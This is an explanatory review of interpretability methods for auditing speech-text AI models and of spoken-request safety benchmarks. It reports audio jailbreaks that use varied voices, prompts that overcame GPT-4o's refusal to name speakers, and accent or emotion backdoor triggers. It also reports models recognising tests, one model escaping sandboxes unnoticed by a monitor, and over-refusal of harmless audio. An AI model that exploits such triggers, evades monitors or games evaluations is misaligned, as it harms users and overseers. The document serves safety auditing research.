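# Auditing speech-text models by examining their internal features and circuits

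## How speech-text models work and how researchers look inside them

A speech-text model is a language model that accepts speech, text or both at once, and replies in text or, in some systems, in a synthetic voice. Papers also call it an audio language model, audio LLM or speech language model. Examples include Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba, Voxtral from Mistral, and Ultravox from Fixie AI. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which makes them convenient to study.

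Most speech-text models contain an older text language model, called the text backbone. Its developers have usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, using written examples. Whether it also refuses spoken requests is a practical safety question. Testers can speak to the model and record what it does. They can also examine the numbers it computes while producing a reply, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that researchers developed the main tools for this on text-only models. Anyone applying them to speech first has to know how sound moves through the model.

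### One spoken question, three designs

Software usually converts recorded speech into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy each frequency band has in each short slice of time. An audio encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of sound, then turns the grid into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Many speech-text models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

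The text backbone cannot use these vectors directly because it expects vectors that stand for words. The audio interface, also called a projector, connector or adapter, maps the encoder's output into the backbone's input space, often after shortening the sequence. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes interfaces that range from a small feed-forward network to more elaborate modules. The backbone then receives a single sequence of vectors, some from the recording and some from typed text such as "Answer the question". It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), which should be "Paris" in this example, then adds it to the sequence and runs again.

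When developers attach the audio parts, they often freeze the backbone's weights or adjust them only slightly, so that the model keeps its language ability. A spoken request therefore passes largely through weights learned from text. Wang and colleagues cite Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o as exceptions that learned from audio and text together in one stage.

A different design turns the sound into discrete tokens. A neural codec or a clustering algorithm matches each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the number of that entry becomes a token. The question about France might become a few dozen numbers, which the model processes in the same sequence as its text tokens. This design also lets the model speak. It predicts audio tokens one at a time, just as it predicts words, and a decoder turns them back into sound. Wang and colleagues describe discrete tokens as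 easier to fit into a language model than continuous vectors, but worse at preserving fine acoustic distinctions. This matters for an audit because a cue that the codebook discards will not appear anywhere in the backbone.

Both designs replaced, or set out to replace, the pipeline, in which a speech recogniser writes out "What is the capital of France?" and an ordinary text model reads the transcript. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard arrangement from the 1990s through the 2010s. Every recognition error passes to the text model, running two systems in sequence adds delay, and the transcript omits the tone of voice. But the pipeline has an advantage for safety work, because the transcript is a complete record of what the text model received, and a person or a filter can read it. A speech-text model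 passes vectors from one part to the next and leaves no such record.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that process a sequence of positions. Each position holds one token or one audio vector. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines a part of Qwen3-Omni that has 48 layers, with 2,048 numbers in each activation.

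A layer does two things at each position. Its attention component brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward component (or MLP) transforms what is at the position already. Neither overwrites the activation. Both add to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward component. The activation after layer 30 is the original input vector plus everything the 30 layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds to it remains available to layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it.

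In these backbones, attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. This matters for audio because the recording often comes before the written question. In the Qwen3-Omni experiments, the answer options came after the audio, so activations at audio positions could not contain information from them. Whatever the researchers read there had to come from the sound or from earlier text.

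After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Qwen3-Omni's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that is represented in the activations. Possible examples are "the speaker is angry" and "this request is harmful". Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron, meaning one number in the activation, often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons awkward units for finding features. A common explanation is that models pack more features into an activation than it has numbers. The survey treats this as a hypothesis that remains unproven for large models.

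Researchers therefore tend to work with directions. A direction is a line through the space of activations along which one property varies, for instance from calm to angry. To measure the property in an activation, they project the activation onto the line and check how far along it falls. Many features vary along a line in this way, at least approximately, but some do not. A direction that works may also be one of several ways the model represents the same property.

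Features describe what an activation contains. To explain how the model produces a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that largely reproduces that behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later, the model predicts "urs". Two attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention component) produce this prediction. One records, at each position, which token came just before, and the other uses that record to find what followed "D" the first time.

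Circuits in larger models are messier. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, so a fair amount of that variation usually comes from elsewhere in the network.

### Reading activations

The simplest way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless spoken requests, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on requests it was not trained on, the activations contain information that separates the groups.

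Many papers score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if a probe scores two harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones at 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms if someone sets the threshold badly.

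A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the harmful recordings all come from one synthetic voice, the classifier may learn to recognize that voice instead of harmful content. A powerful classifier may even learn meaningless patterns. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well, its score on the real labels is no evidence about the feature.

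The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text model that has processed text about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower". The same calculation can reveal words at audio positions that the model has never written out.

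The lens relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one, and often they do not. Its results for early layers are noisy. The lens also shows only what a vocabulary token can express, so a rising intonation may not show up even if the activation encodes it well.

Probes and lenses find what the researcher already thought to look for, or what the vocabulary can name. A sparse autoencoder casts a wider net. It is a separate network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

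f = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned numbers, g sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. An activation of 2,048 numbers with an eightfold expansion gives 16,384 possible features. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between h and ĥ, and a sparsity penalty, which is the total size of the values in f multiplied by a constant the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes most of the values in f to zero. If training succeeds, each activation becomes a combination of a few features, and a person can name a feature by examining the recordings that activate it most strongly.

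A heavy sparsity penalty produces tidy features but a poor copy of the activation, and it also shrinks the values of features that are plainly present. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values, commonly between 32 and 150 of them. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary almost never switch on. The features' names are also human guesses, which a good reconstruction does not confirm.

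### Changing activations

Researchers can test whether the model depends on a part of its computation by ablating that part, which means removing or neutralising it. If a behaviour disappears, the part was necessary for it, at least in that setting. The part can be an attention head, a whole layer or a single direction in the model's activations. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract each activation's component along it.

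It is hard to decide what to put in place of the removed part. Zeros are the easy choice, but the network may never have had zeros there during training, and it may fail just because the input is unusual. The average activation over many inputs is safer, but not always safe. Rai and colleagues relay the example of normal activations that lie on a circle. Their average lies at the centre, where no normal activation is found. Using the activation from another real input avoids this problem. A careful study also removes a random part of the same size to see how much damage any removal does.

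In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs, rather than removing one. The direction can be found, for example, by subtracting the average activation for calm speech from the average for angry speech, and the researcher adds some multiple of it. If the replies change as though the speaker were angry, the direction can influence the output. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered. Many directions will change the output somehow if added strongly enough, so researchers also check whether unrelated behaviour changes.

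### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The standard recipe comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who wanted to know where a text model recalls facts. Their example was the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

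1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model mostly loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one position, and let the model finish.

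The indirect effect of that activation is the difference between the last two runs:

indirect effect = P(right answer, restored) − P(right answer, corrupted)

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 in the corrupted run after one activation is restored. The indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so restoring that activation reverses half of the 0.70 drop caused by the corruption.

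Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. A single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 of those points. That is strikingly concentrated, given that the fact could in principle have been anywhere in the network.

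Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, applied the same method to audio. They corrupted the input by replacing the recording with silence of the same length, and asked the models about the speaker's gender, emotion or language, or which animal was making the noise. They then restored the activations at all the text positions of one layer and computed the recovery rate, which is the indirect effect divided by the total loss (one half in the example above). In two Qwen audio models, restoration had almost no effect until about the last third of the layers, where it had a large effect. In two DeSTA models, from National Taiwan University and collaborators, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, the effect for emotion and gender peaked earlier than in either family.

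These curves suggest where information from the recording reaches the text positions, but some of their shape follows from the method. The model computes its answer from the last text position, so restoring every text position at the top layer must recover the answer. The informative part is how early the curves begin to rise. The method also partly explains why the final token has the largest effect in all five models, a finding that Chen and colleagues interpret as a bottleneck where the model retrieves the audio. Meng and colleagues had also seen strong effects just before the prediction and called them unsurprising.

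What a patching experiment tests depends on which activations are restored. Chen and colleagues restored those at text positions. The Qwen3-Omni study blanked out the recording and then restored activations at the audio positions in one band of layers, which tests whether those activations carry the information needed for the answer. To measure the effect, Rai and colleagues generally recommend the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because the raw probability can hide components that work against the right answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) sensibly concludes from earlier work that a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up, not a full account of the model's algorithm.

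Patching every component one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each activation. It needs only two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, but its results are approximate. Researchers can also combine these methods. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) first used probes to follow tone of voice from the audio encoder to the audio interface. It then used attribution patching to find the components behind the model's decision, and checked whether those components could reproduce the output by themselves.

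### Decodable and causally used

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and causally used if changing it in the activations changes what the model does. Decodable properties are often not causally used, because the activations contain much information that later layers never use.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Ultravox to predict the loudness and pitch of the voice. At layer 31, the probes still accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in loudness and 31 per cent of the variation in pitch. When Billa erased the directions that carried loudness and pitch, accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* fell only from 40.8 to 37.7 per cent. Erasing the directions that predict the words of the transcript reduced accuracy to zero. This suggests that Ultravox depends on the words and makes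 little use of how they sound, even though it encodes loudness and pitch.

The results of the causal half of the experiment also need careful interpretation. On a task with only two possible answers, judging whether a film review is positive, erasing the text directions again gave an accuracy of zero. A model that had only lost the information would guess and score about 50 per cent. Billa kept the erasure in place while the model wrote its answer, so it probably stopped the model from giving a usable answer at all. Removing a random set of directions of the same size lowered accuracy on this task by less than two points, so the damage is specific to text. However, this result does not establish that the model needs the transcript to judge the review. Erasing loudness and pitch hurt the sorting of news stories by topic more than it hurt emotion recognition, which is odd if those directions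 carry only the sound of the voice. Billa suspects that artefacts of the synthetic voices in the news recordings are the cause.

A model may still use a property even if erasing it has little effect. The model may hold a second copy elsewhere, or another component may take over when one fails. Barez and colleagues warn that an erasure that changes nothing leaves open whether the model uses the property.

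A probe may be enough for an auditor who wants to build an alarm for harmful spoken requests, since the alarm can act on the probe's reading whether or not the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues cite probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, the inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour researchers had trained into a text model. But an auditor who wants to claim that a model will refuse harmful requests because it detects the harm needs to show that the refusal depends on that detection, which a probe cannot do.

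## The case for auditing speech-text models from the inside

An interpretability audit assesses a model's safety with evidence from its internals as well as its outputs. It takes more work than an output test because the auditor has to obtain the model's activations and interpret them. Outsiders can obtain activations from open models, but they need the developer's help for closed ones. The case for the extra work starts from three facts about speech-text models: a spoken request comes in far more forms than a typed one, most safety training used text, and a bad reply doesn't show which part of the system failed.

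### One request, many recordings

Speaking a question instead of typing it adds an accent, a pitch, a speed, a mood and background sound, any of which might change the model's reply. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven groups of English accents, three age groups and nine background sounds for one set of test recordings. With two genders and the option of no background sound, that allows 7 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 420 versions of a single sentence, without varying emotion or speed. Testing 100 requests in every version would require 42,000 recordings.

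In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to ten open models in synthetic speech, and on average 7.1 per cent of the plain readings drew an unsafe reply. They then generated several versions of each request, with different languages, accents, emotions, ages and speeds. On average, at least one version drew an unsafe reply for 45.8 per cent of the requests.

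Part of that rise may come from the number of attempts. If each version had an independent 7.1 per cent chance of getting an unsafe reply, eight versions would produce at least one 1 − 0.929⁸ = 45 per cent of the time. Changing the language also changes the words, so the voice cannot explain the whole rise. But users can also make repeated attempts, and a developer has to consider the worst version as well as the average one.

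A larger space of inputs does not always produce more varied behaviour. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that when the words themselves stated a job candidate's gender or background, Gemini-3-Pro treated candidates neutrally about 53 per cent of the time, whether the voices were plain or varied.

An auditor who looks inside the model still faces the sampling problem, because every activation comes from a particular recording. But many recordings of the same request may produce nearly the same activations by the middle layers. If so, the auditor could study how the model responds to that shared pattern, and use the recordings to check that it is shared.

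### Spoken and written requests compared

Benchmarks give conflicting results on how well safety training on text carries over to speech, so an auditor cannot assume that the many existing text tests are enough.

The strongest evidence of a safety gap between speech and text comes from *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked volunteers to record harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages. They played each recording to eight models with a short typed follow-up, such as a question about whether the statement was true, and also tested entirely typed requests. The models did worst overall with speech, giving unsafe or borderline replies in 10 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

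That comparison changes the layout of the request as well as the medium. In a cleaner part of the experiment, the researchers left the typed request unchanged and attached a recording of silence or background noise. This raised the rate of unsafe and borderline replies in most of the open models, by as much as 20 per cent in Voxtral. Silence adds nothing to the meaning of a request, so the models must be reacting to the presence of audio itself.

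By contrast, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models refused the same explicitly harmful requests about equally often in text and in speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1 per cent of clearly spoken requests and 82.5 per cent of written English ones. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio than to text, while Qwen2 tended to do the opposite.

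The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. Qwen3-Omni is the only model in both RedVox and VoxSafeBench, and it does well on spoken requests in both. In RedVox, 3.4 per cent of its replies were fully unsafe, compared with about 25 per cent of Voxtral's. Refusal learned from text can evidently carry over to speech, though it doesn't in every model.

Other safeguards carry over less well from text to speech. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed credentials such as account numbers in 23.9 per cent of written tests and 77.7 per cent of clearly spoken ones. The gap is widest where the words are harmless and only the sound indicates a risk. In one VoxSafeBench task, the speaker sounds like a child and asks how to do something suitable only for adults, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every such request and Qwen3-Omni 98.2 per cent of them, although the prompt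 had reminded both models that the speaker might matter. The best text model responded suitably 92.5 per cent of the time when given the same requests with a note that the speaker was a child.

Most of these voices were synthetic. When the researchers had three adults re-record part of the benchmark, the average scores changed by at most 3.2 points, but this check left out the child voices.

Models also make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless inputs. *AOR-Bench* (2026) combines alarming speech with background audio that makes it harmless in context, and models that ignore the background refuse it.

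The argument from text-based training is therefore fairly weak for plainly harmful requests, at least in the better models, but much stronger for risks that don't appear in a transcript.

### Finding the stage that failed

When Qwen3-Omni gives a child instructions for using a drill, it may have failed to detect that the speaker was a child. It may also have detected this but not acted on it, or it may have no rule against giving children such advice. These failures all produce the same reply but need different repairs.

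Wang, Liu and colleagues told these apart without examining any activations. They asked each model whether the speaker was a child or an adult, and in a separate test they stated the speaker's age in writing. Gemini-3-Pro identified the speaker correctly 83.1 per cent of the time. It responded suitably to only 39.5 per cent of the original recordings but to 85.0 per cent with the written note, so its main weakness is acting on what it detects. Kimi-Audio identified the speaker correctly 1.3 per cent of the time, so it probably missed the voice altogether. When angry speakers asked about dangerous tools, Gemini-3-Pro responded suitably only 32.0 per cent of the time, even with a written note about the anger. It seems not to have learned that it should calm the speaker first.

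A few extra prompts produced a useful diagnosis with little effort, which is a real objection to internal audits. But a direct question is a new input, and it may prompt the model to extract information it would not extract when answering a question about drills. To find out whether the child's age was available during the original reply, auditors have to examine the activations from that reply.

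*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models on harmful requests that mix languages and found that models with strong speech understanding were among the easiest to mislead. This makes poor comprehension an unlikely cause of the failures, but here too the results don't show which stage failed.

Harmless replies can mislead an auditor too. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model in RedVox, yet 9.9 per cent of its replies were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. A later version with better comprehension might answer some of those requests.

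### Models that recognise tests

Another reason to want more than output tests applies to AI models in general, not just those that handle speech. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) is a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on how well people can oversee AI agents. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

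凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try.

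None of the tests in that account used speech, though AISI did test speech in a separate June 2026 benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. The December findings are a reason to look for evidence beyond replies and written reasoning, but they don't show that voice models recognise tests, or that examining activations would solve the problem.

Output tests still have some value when models are aware of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test works heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

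### What an auditor might look for

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's risks and safety tests, is an early source of features to examine. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cites it for OpenAI's ban on inferring a speaker's identity, gender or emotional state from the voice. Later research adds more features.

| Feature | What an auditor would ask | Where the concern comes from |
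|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Does the model detect that a spoken request is dangerous? | Text safety, since tested on speech by Savoldi and colleagues |
| Refusal | What makes the model decline, and does it decline harmless requests? | Text safety; *AOR-Bench* for speech |
| Speaker identity | Can the model recognise a person by voice? | Published speech risk: He and colleagues |
| Inferred traits | Do gender, age or accent affect its decisions? | Published speech risk: He and colleagues |
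| Emotion | Does it infer mood, and does mood affect refusal? | Published speech risk: He and colleagues, Feng and colleagues |
| Reliance on text over audio | Does it follow the words and ignore the sound? | Speech benchmarks, including VoxSafeBench |
| Invented speech | Does it respond to words that nobody said? | A general problem of made-up output; Savoldi and colleagues check for unrelated replies |
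| Hidden triggers | Does some sound switch off its safeguards? | Published speech risk: Feng and colleagues |

There is strong evidence that GPT-4o can identify some speakers by their voices. He et al. collected recordings of twelve public figures from videos released after GPT-4o's training data ended, and removed clips that the model could identify from the transcript alone. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to name speakers, but simple prompts usually overcame this training. When the model answered, it correctly named Donald Trump every time, Barack Obama 64.4 per cent of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5 per cent of the time.

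Their evidence on gender is thinner. They had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked whether each speaker deserved a promotion. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65 per cent) and 8 of the 23 female ones (34.8 per cent). A handful of different answers would close much of that gap, and Qwen2-Audio favoured the women in the same test. The larger VoxSafeBench comparison makes the concern more credible. When Gemini-3-Flash chose unfairly between matched speakers, its choices leaned towards the stereotype in all five comparisons, which covered accent, emotion, background noise and gender.

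Developers' documents for newer voice models do not address much of this list. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 speech models and found a documented safety evaluation for only 11. They recorded which languages and inputs each developer had tested and whether people had checked the results, but not whether anyone had examined activations.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live-1, the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users, the company trained the model for safety with the same infrastructure as its flagship models. GPT-Live-1 can pass complex work to other models, and the card's evaluations measure its performance with that help. This matches what users get, but a safe answer may come from a different model, so such evaluations provide little evidence about the voice model's own internals.

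### Four claims an audit can make

Suppose an auditor examines how a model handles the child with the drill. A probe is enough to support the claim that the model represents the speaker's age. To claim that the model uses that information, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by ablating the age direction, and show that the output changes.

A shift in the output may still be too small to change behaviour. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) measures interventions with a score based on the first token of the reply, where a higher score means more refusal. If a model refuses whenever such a score is above zero, an intervention that lowers the score from 6 to 2 shows that the model uses the feature, but the user still gets a refusal. Lowering it to −1 would change the model's behaviour. The auditor should then read the whole reply,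 because a model can begin by agreeing and refuse a sentence later.

The hardest claim to support is that a dangerous feature is absent. A probe can miss a dangerous feature because it reads the wrong layer, or because the model stores the feature in a form the probe cannot read. The auditor may also be using recordings that don't activate it. Feng and colleagues cite two studies in which an accent or an emotion worked as a hidden trigger, even when the attackers had altered only a small share of the training data. If none of the auditor's recordings has the right accent, the trigger will not fire, and the audit can easily miss it.

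Testing more recordings rules out rare failures only slowly. If an auditor tests n randomly chosen recordings and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 recordings without a failure, the model could still fail on one in every thousand, and even that limit applies only to voices like those in the sample. To claim more, the auditor needs a method that can find a trigger without playing the right sound, and some proof that the method finds known triggers.

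### Limiting what the model receives

A developer can also make a feature absent by design. The text model in a pipeline cannot recognise the speaker's voice because it receives only the transcript. This is the appeal of the rival proposal from He and colleagues, who apply the principle of least privilege, a rule from information security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. They argue that developers should ask whether a task requires a model that processes sound directly before deploying one, and that many tasks do not.

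One of their experiments supports the proposal well. The researchers told models they were working in a legal office where emotion recognition was forbidden, then asked them to identify the emotion in 174 recordings. GPT-4o refused only 43.1 per cent of the time, but it refused every time when given transcripts instead of recordings.

However, transcripts can contain more errors for some accents than for others. Wang, Liu and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that Whisper transcribed badly, which removed 9.2 per cent of the African English clips and between 1.4 and 5.3 per cent of the clips in each Chinese variety. Poor synthesis may account for some of the difference, but a pipeline might not treat all speakers equally.

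A transcript also removes cues that help protect people, such as a child's voice or the sound of a bystander within earshot. The written notes in VoxSafeBench suggest a compromise in which a separate classifier adds a short label, such as "the speaker is a child", and the system withholds everything else about the voice. Anyone could read the labels, but some would be wrong.

For an assistant that sets timers or takes dictation, withholding the sound from the model seems better than auditing what the model does with it. Internal audits are easier to justify when the task depends on the voice, as in language teaching or emotional support. He and colleagues also raise the possibility of new architectures that let some audio information through and block the rest. A developer who built an audio interface to discard speaker identity would need to test whether a probe could still recover it from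 the vectors that reach the text backbone.

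## Silent transcription and factual recall from speech

In a pipeline, an auditor can read the transcript that the text model received. Some speech-text models build a rough transcript in their middle layers without being trained to transcribe. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) found such transcripts in models that process speech as discrete tokens. Reading them would give an auditor part of the record that a pipeline provides. But a model may represent the spoken words correctly and still respond to them differently than to typed ones. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a spoken name triggers the recall of facts in the same way a written name does.

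### Spoken words in the middle layers

Sternberg and colleagues studied interleaved models, whose training data switches between speech and text in mid-sentence. For example, "The train to Leeds" might appear as text, "was late" as speech tokens and "again" as text. Each word appears in only one form, so the model never gets a recording and its transcript side by side. It is trained only to predict the next token. The study's main model starts from Meta's Llama 3.2 and comes from Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, found that interleaved models make better use of extra computing power than models trained on speech alone.

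The researchers gave the models 282 short prompts in a synthetic voice, such as "The capital of France is". They then tried to read each spoken word from the activations at its speech tokens, using three methods:

- The logit lens ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary.
- The latent lens compares the activation with written words. For each word, the researchers averaged the activations that the same model computes when it processes the word in written passages. They then ranked the words by how closely their averages pointed in the same direction as the speech activation.
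- A linear probe, trained separately for each layer on five million speech-token positions, predicts which word the speaker is saying.

The probe provides the weakest evidence of transcription because it learns which sounds go with which words during training. The two lenses don't learn this mapping, so if the word appears in their output, the model itself has put it into a form close to text.

The scoring is generous, because a word counts as recovered if it is among the top ten candidates at any of its speech tokens, in any layer. A typical word covers six speech tokens and the main model has 28 layers, which gives about 170 lists of ten, so a common word could appear by chance. To measure this, the researchers also scored, for every spoken word, 20 other words of similar frequency in written text. In natural speech, the latent lens recovered 40.3 per cent of the spoken words and 6.3 per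 cent of these control words. The probe recovered 89.4 per cent of the spoken words and 8.2 per cent of the control words.

| Model | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one third interleaved data | 61.9 / 71.7 | 68.1 / 40.3 | 87.7 / 89.4 |
| Llama 3.2, two thirds interleaved data | 49.0 / 57.7 | 71.9 / 51.7 | 81.7 / 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5, one third interleaved data | 32.9 / 40.8 | 58.7 / 43.6 | 87.1 / 88.0 |

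*Percentage of spoken words recovered: synthetic prompts / natural speech.*

The natural speech consisted of 2,100 utterances from seven collections, and the results varied widely across collections. With the main model, the latent lens recovered 76.3 per cent of the words in one collection and 24.5 per cent in recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles aloud.

The effect remains under stricter scoring, but the figures are lower. For the main model on the synthetic prompts, the logit lens score drops from 61.9 to 37.2 per cent if the word has to be the top candidate. It drops to about 34 per cent if the word has to be in the top ten at its last speech token, and to 9 per cent at its first, when most of the word is still to come. The reading often develops as more of the word is heard, so "kingdom" first appears as "king", and "Pakistan" as "pack". Sometimes the final reading is wrong,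 as when "lime" becomes "line".

The researchers also summed the logit lens probabilities of all speech tokens and of all text tokens at each layer. Speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2, then text tokens until about layer 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28, where the model prepares to predict the next piece of audio. Text tokens far outnumber the 500 speech units, which could inflate their total, but the pattern held when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens. With written input, text tokens dominate at every layer.

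The middle layers also contain predictions of what comes next. During the prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appears in these layers although nobody has said it. At the last word of the prompts, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates 41.6 per cent of the time, so speech sometimes leads the main model to recall the fact.

### Text pretraining and interleaved data

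To find out where the transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained their own versions of Llama 3.2 and applied the logit lens to each.

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One third interleaved | 48.8 |
| Text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1 |
| Text model | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7 |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8 |
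| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 |
| Random weights | One third interleaved | 2.2 |
| Random weights | Speech and text, not interleaved | 5.8 |

Transcription was strong only in models that had both text pretraining and interleaved data. A model with both still failed when interleaved data made up five sixths of the training tokens, possibly because it then got too little pure speech and pure text. The original model from Maimon and colleagues, built with the same recipe as the model in the first row, scored 61.9 per cent. Two models built alike can therefore differ by 13 points, but the drop to single figures is much larger.

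This comparison used only the logit lens, and the low-scoring models may still represent the words in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. The lens can work well on one model and fail on another of nearly the same design, so auditors need to check it against known recordings each time.

Models that transcribed more were also better at preferring true spoken statements to false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This doesn't show that transcription helps recall, because text pretraining could produce the correlation by itself. It teaches a model facts and, with interleaving, also leads it to transcribe. Sternberg and colleagues did not intervene on the transcription, and they say their methods cannot show whether the models use it.

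The causal evidence comes from other models. When Billa erased the text directions from Qwen2-Audio, accuracy fell to zero on all five tasks, as it had in Ultravox. A random erasure of the same size reduced accuracy at sorting news stories only from 80.6 to 74.0 per cent. The zeros probably overstate both models' reliance on the transcript. Neither model takes in speech as discrete tokens, so the result may not apply to interleaved models.

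### Recalling a fact from a spoken name

Modica and colleagues studied SpiritLM, an interleaved model that Meta built by further training the text model Llama 2 on speech and text (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024, *Spirit LM*). Modica and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' activation patching experiment on the same set of factual statements, once in writing and once in synthetic speech.

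The experiment corrupts the name of the subject, such as "Windows Media Player" in a statement about who developed it. In writing, the name's tokens are easy to find. In speech, the researchers had to locate them by forced alignment:

1. A speech recogniser estimates the probability of each letter in each short slice of the recording.
2. An algorithm finds the most probable way to spread the letters of the known transcript, in order, across the slices.
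3. Grouping the letters into words gives each word a start and end time. Multiplying these times by the number of speech tokens per second gives the word's token positions.

For example, if a name is spoken from 0.80 to 1.24 seconds and the model uses 25 tokens per second, the name spans tokens 20 to 31. The researchers could then add noise to those tokens and continue as they had for text.

With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the original Llama 2. The effects were strong around the subject's name, especially in the feed-forward components of the middle layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were far weaker and spread over more layers, though a faint effect remained around the name.

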